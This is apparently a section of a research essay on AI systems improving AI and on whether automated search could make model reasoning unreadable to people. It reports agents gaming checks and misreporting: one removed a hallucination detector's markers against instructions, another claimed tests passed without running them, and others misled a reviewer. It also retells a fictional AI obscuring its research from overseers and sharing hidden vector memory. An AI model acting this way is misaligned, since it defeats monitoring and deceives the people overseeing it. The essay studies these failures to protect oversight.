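Disclosure rules and limits on training assume that people decide how AI models work. AI agents already do some of the design work, and Pachocki expects AI to drive more and more of its own development. Self-directed optimization is the improvement of AI systems by AI systems, whether or not a single program rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that agents, people and automated tests can share the work, and that the process becomes recursive when improvements from one round help produce the next.

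In September 2026 OpenAI still depended on people for much of its AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and that researchers handed over very little high-level planning to the agents. People still set the research priorities, so they could make readable reasoning one of them.

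### What an AI system can change

An AI agent combines a model with a scaffold, the surrounding code that includes prompts, tools and programs that check the model's work. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a self-improving system as fixed weights plus code that the agent can edit. An agent that edits only its scaffold can't add new paths through the network, so it can't move long reasoning from text into vectors. But it could shorten the written reasoning, for instance by adding an instruction to be brief.

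An agent that searches for better architectures or training methods could cause any of the four kinds of loss. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a search that ran for hundreds of GPU-hours, in which one language model filled every research role, from proposing designs to interpreting the results.

An agent can also shape its successor, for example by writing the data it is trained on. The techniques may be the same, but here the agent might prefer a particular result.

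### Searching by score

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, built a system called ASI-Arch that designs, trains and tests new architectures. It ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, a cheaper alternative to the mechanism that standard transformers use to look back at earlier tokens, and found 105 designs that beat the existing ones in its tests. It ranked designs by

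fitness = (improvement in predicting text + improvement on benchmarks + rating by an AI judge) / 3

The judge assessed complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. No part of the formula measures whether people can follow a model's reasoning. This did no harm here because the models were small and the tests didn't require written reasoning. But if a search used the same formula on reasoning models, even a slight gain in fitness would outweigh any loss of readability.

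A search that tries more designs is also more likely to find a workable, unreadable substitute for written reasoning. Suppose one design in a thousand is such a substitute. A team that tries 20 designs then has a 2% chance of finding at least one, while a search that tries 1,773 has an 83% chance. These figures assume that the designs are independent, but ASI-Arch's weren't, because it built new designs by modifying its best earlier ones and took about half of its ideas from human papers.

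Some searches can also get past the local optimum that protects reasoning in natural language. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a coding agent repeatedly modify its own scaffold. They kept an archive of every version that could still edit code, and any of these could become the parent of the next version. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the software problems, up from 20% at the start. Two of its ancestors had scored worse than their own parents, and gradient descent rarely gets through dips like these.

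Limits on computing can accidentally protect written reasoning. ASI-Arch stopped any training run that took more than twice as long as the baseline. That rule would eliminate a design that needed three full passes for every batch of text, but probably not the vector feedback that Wang and colleagues tested, which added about 28% to the computation.

### A fictional example

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, imagines where such a search could lead. In March 2027, thousands of automated researchers at a fictional company help develop neuralese. The company also repeatedly trains its model, Agent-3, to reach in a single step conclusions that previously required long thought. That training would remove reasoning from the text even without a new architecture. By September, Agent-3 has to oversee its successor, Agent-4, whose vectors are as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's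 are to people.

In one of the two endings, the company returns to a model that thinks in English. That model speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so the company gives up about 71% of the speed for readable reasoning.

These numbers are guesses, and the story illustrates, but isn't evidence for, the argument that readable reasoning would be lost. *AI 2027* acknowledges that the first systems to automate AI research may still think in mostly faithful English, which would make misaligned goals much easier to notice.

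### An agent that disabled its error detector

Zhang and colleagues also ran their system on a safety problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the agent, sometimes made up tool use when its input became very long. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed, although it hadn't run any. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored each new agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks. An agent earned up to one point for not making up tool use, and then up to one more for using real tools throughout. A hidden detector relied on markers that the software attached to genuine tool use.

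Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer flag them. A search that kept only the highest score would have chosen this agent.

It isn't clear that the agent was trying to cheat. Its comments describe the change as routine code tidying, and the change improved the score whatever the reason for it. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also found that this kind of behaviour was more common when the agent could see how the detector worked.

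The markers weren't written reasoning, but a score based on alarms from a monitor that reads reasoning would have the same weakness. Baker and colleagues found this with their coding agent. Zhang and colleagues could trace the missing markers because the change was in ordinary code and the system had archived every version. A similar change spread across billions of weights would be much harder to find.

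### Agents that reduced misbehaviour

Automated search can also improve safety when the score measures it well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten included deception, reward hacking and telling users what they want to hear. The agents invented training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single GPU.

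For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also worked on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because the 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150.

The agents' score was harder to game than ASI-Arch's because it was a geometric mean of results on several tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated what fraction of the gap to a perfect result a method had closed. They then multiplied these *n* fractions together and took the *n*th root, so a method that closed none of the gap on one test scored zero overall.

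A developer could protect readable reasoning in the same way. Suppose, as an invented example, that a search rates designs on three measures of performance and one of readability, each from 0 to 1:

| | Each performance measure | Readability | Average without readability | Average with readability | Geometric mean with readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable design | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
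| Unreadable design | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The unreadable design wins on either average because its large gain in performance outweighs its poor readability, but it loses on the geometric mean. So adding readability to a score may not be enough if a big enough gain elsewhere can make up for losing it.

Chen and colleagues didn't include monitorability in their score, so a method that reduced deception but made a model's reasoning less informative could have passed all their tests. They did require readable records of the research. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and a monitor rejected the method if the paper didn't match the code or left out an important detail.

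They also checked the agents' reasoning for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer. The true number could be higher, since the monitor may have missed cheating that the agents didn't write about.

Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. The same probably applies to readable reasoning. An agent can measure accuracy on short problems within minutes, but it needs several days to find out whether a model's reasoning stays informative through a task of that length.

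A readability score also protects the text only while the system can't change the score. Zhang and colleagues kept the rules of their search fixed, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The edited procedure might not include the score. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring designs in which one part of the system can halt the rest and can't be modified by the agent.

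### Checking a successor

An AI system trying to build a successor that shares its aims would need some way to check the successor's aims. If it did this by reading the successor's reasoning, that reasoning would only have to be readable to the AI system, not to humans.

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has to solve its own alignment problem before it can safely build Agent-5. To do so, it learns how its own network works and rewrites much of it in code that is readable but "very long and arcane". When people ask about the research, it gives needlessly confusing explanations, because clear ones would help them align it. Because Agent-4 wants to be able to check its successor, it makes the system easier for itself to understand, but no easier for people.

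An AI that supported human oversight would have a better reason to keep its successors readable by people. Even then, people might come to rely on a chain of AI checkers. In the more hopeful ending, people can read a model called Safer-2, but only Safer-2 can read the more advanced Safer-3. If each link in such a chain has an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row are sound is about 60%.

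*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-run alignment research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Another AI checker might have the same blind spots and miss the same errors.

The argument also assumes that AI systems have lasting aims for their successors, and that reading a successor's text is the best way to check it. An AI could instead test its successor's behaviour or examine its internal numbers. In the closest real case, which relied on behaviour, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated test of alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. The result shows that an AI can help to align a somewhat stronger one. Because the researchers chose the test,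 it doesn't show what an AI would try to preserve if it could choose.

### A shared language

AI systems that work with people, or with AI from other developers, need a language that both sides understand. Mixing reasoning with messages, as Pachocki described, could therefore help keep the reasoning in ordinary language. But only the messages have to be readable, so a model could reason in vectors and translate just its conclusions into English.

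Copies of the same model might not need English even to send each other messages. In the scenario *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-4 share a memory made of vectors, and they start writing to each other in English only after a committee locks that memory.

Today's research agents share their work in text. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, five agents posted results to a forum. When the researchers removed the forum in a test on flattery, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each version was run only once. The drop shows the value of sharing results, but the experiment didn't test whether they needed to be in English, since all five agents were copies of one model and had no way to exchange vectors.

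Agents can also use text as memory. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that people can inspect what an agent has learned if it stores its lessons as text, and reports signs of reward hacking during this learning. In *AgentDSE* (2026), an agent searching for better computer hardware wrote down the hypothesis behind each design and how the design performed. Agents may well keep writing records like these, because they use them too. But the records describe the search, and the model it produces could still be unreadable. For example, an agent could explain in clear English why a model that reasons in vectors got the highest score.

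### An experiment that would test it

Nobody seems to have let AI agents redesign a model that reasons at length and then measured whether people could still follow its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues changed only the scaffold, Xu and colleagues' models didn't reason in writing, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure monitorability.

A direct test could start with an open reasoning model and tasks that take it thousands of tokens, since vectors can already replace short written solutions. Agents would be free to change its prompts, training and architecture under one of four conditions:

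- The score covers only accuracy and running costs.
- The score is the same, but the agents also receive a written instruction that people must be able to oversee the finished model.
- The score includes monitorability as part of an average.
- The score includes monitorability as part of a geometric mean.

Human researchers could work with the first score and the same budget, to separate the effect of automation from that of the score. The finished models would then take monitorability tests that the agents had never seen, with their reasoning read by people, a model from another developer, and a copy of the model that did the redesigning. If the copy understood the reasoning much better than people did, the agents would have kept it checkable by AI but not readable by people. Each finished model could then design the next one, which would show whether small losses build up over several generations.

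Ten searches per condition would be enough to detect a large effect. For example, if eight of ten searches lost readable reasoning under one score and two of ten did under another, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

The computing time needed depends mainly on what the agents are allowed to change. For training methods, 40 searches would take about 3,000 GPU-hours if each ran 150 half-hour trials, as in Chen and colleagues' work, although half an hour may be too short to retrain a reasoning model properly. For new architectures, 40 searches could take around 800,000 GPU-hours, since ASI-Arch used about 20,000 for its whole project. A university group could probably afford to test training methods, but testing new architectures as well would probably require a large AI company or a government.
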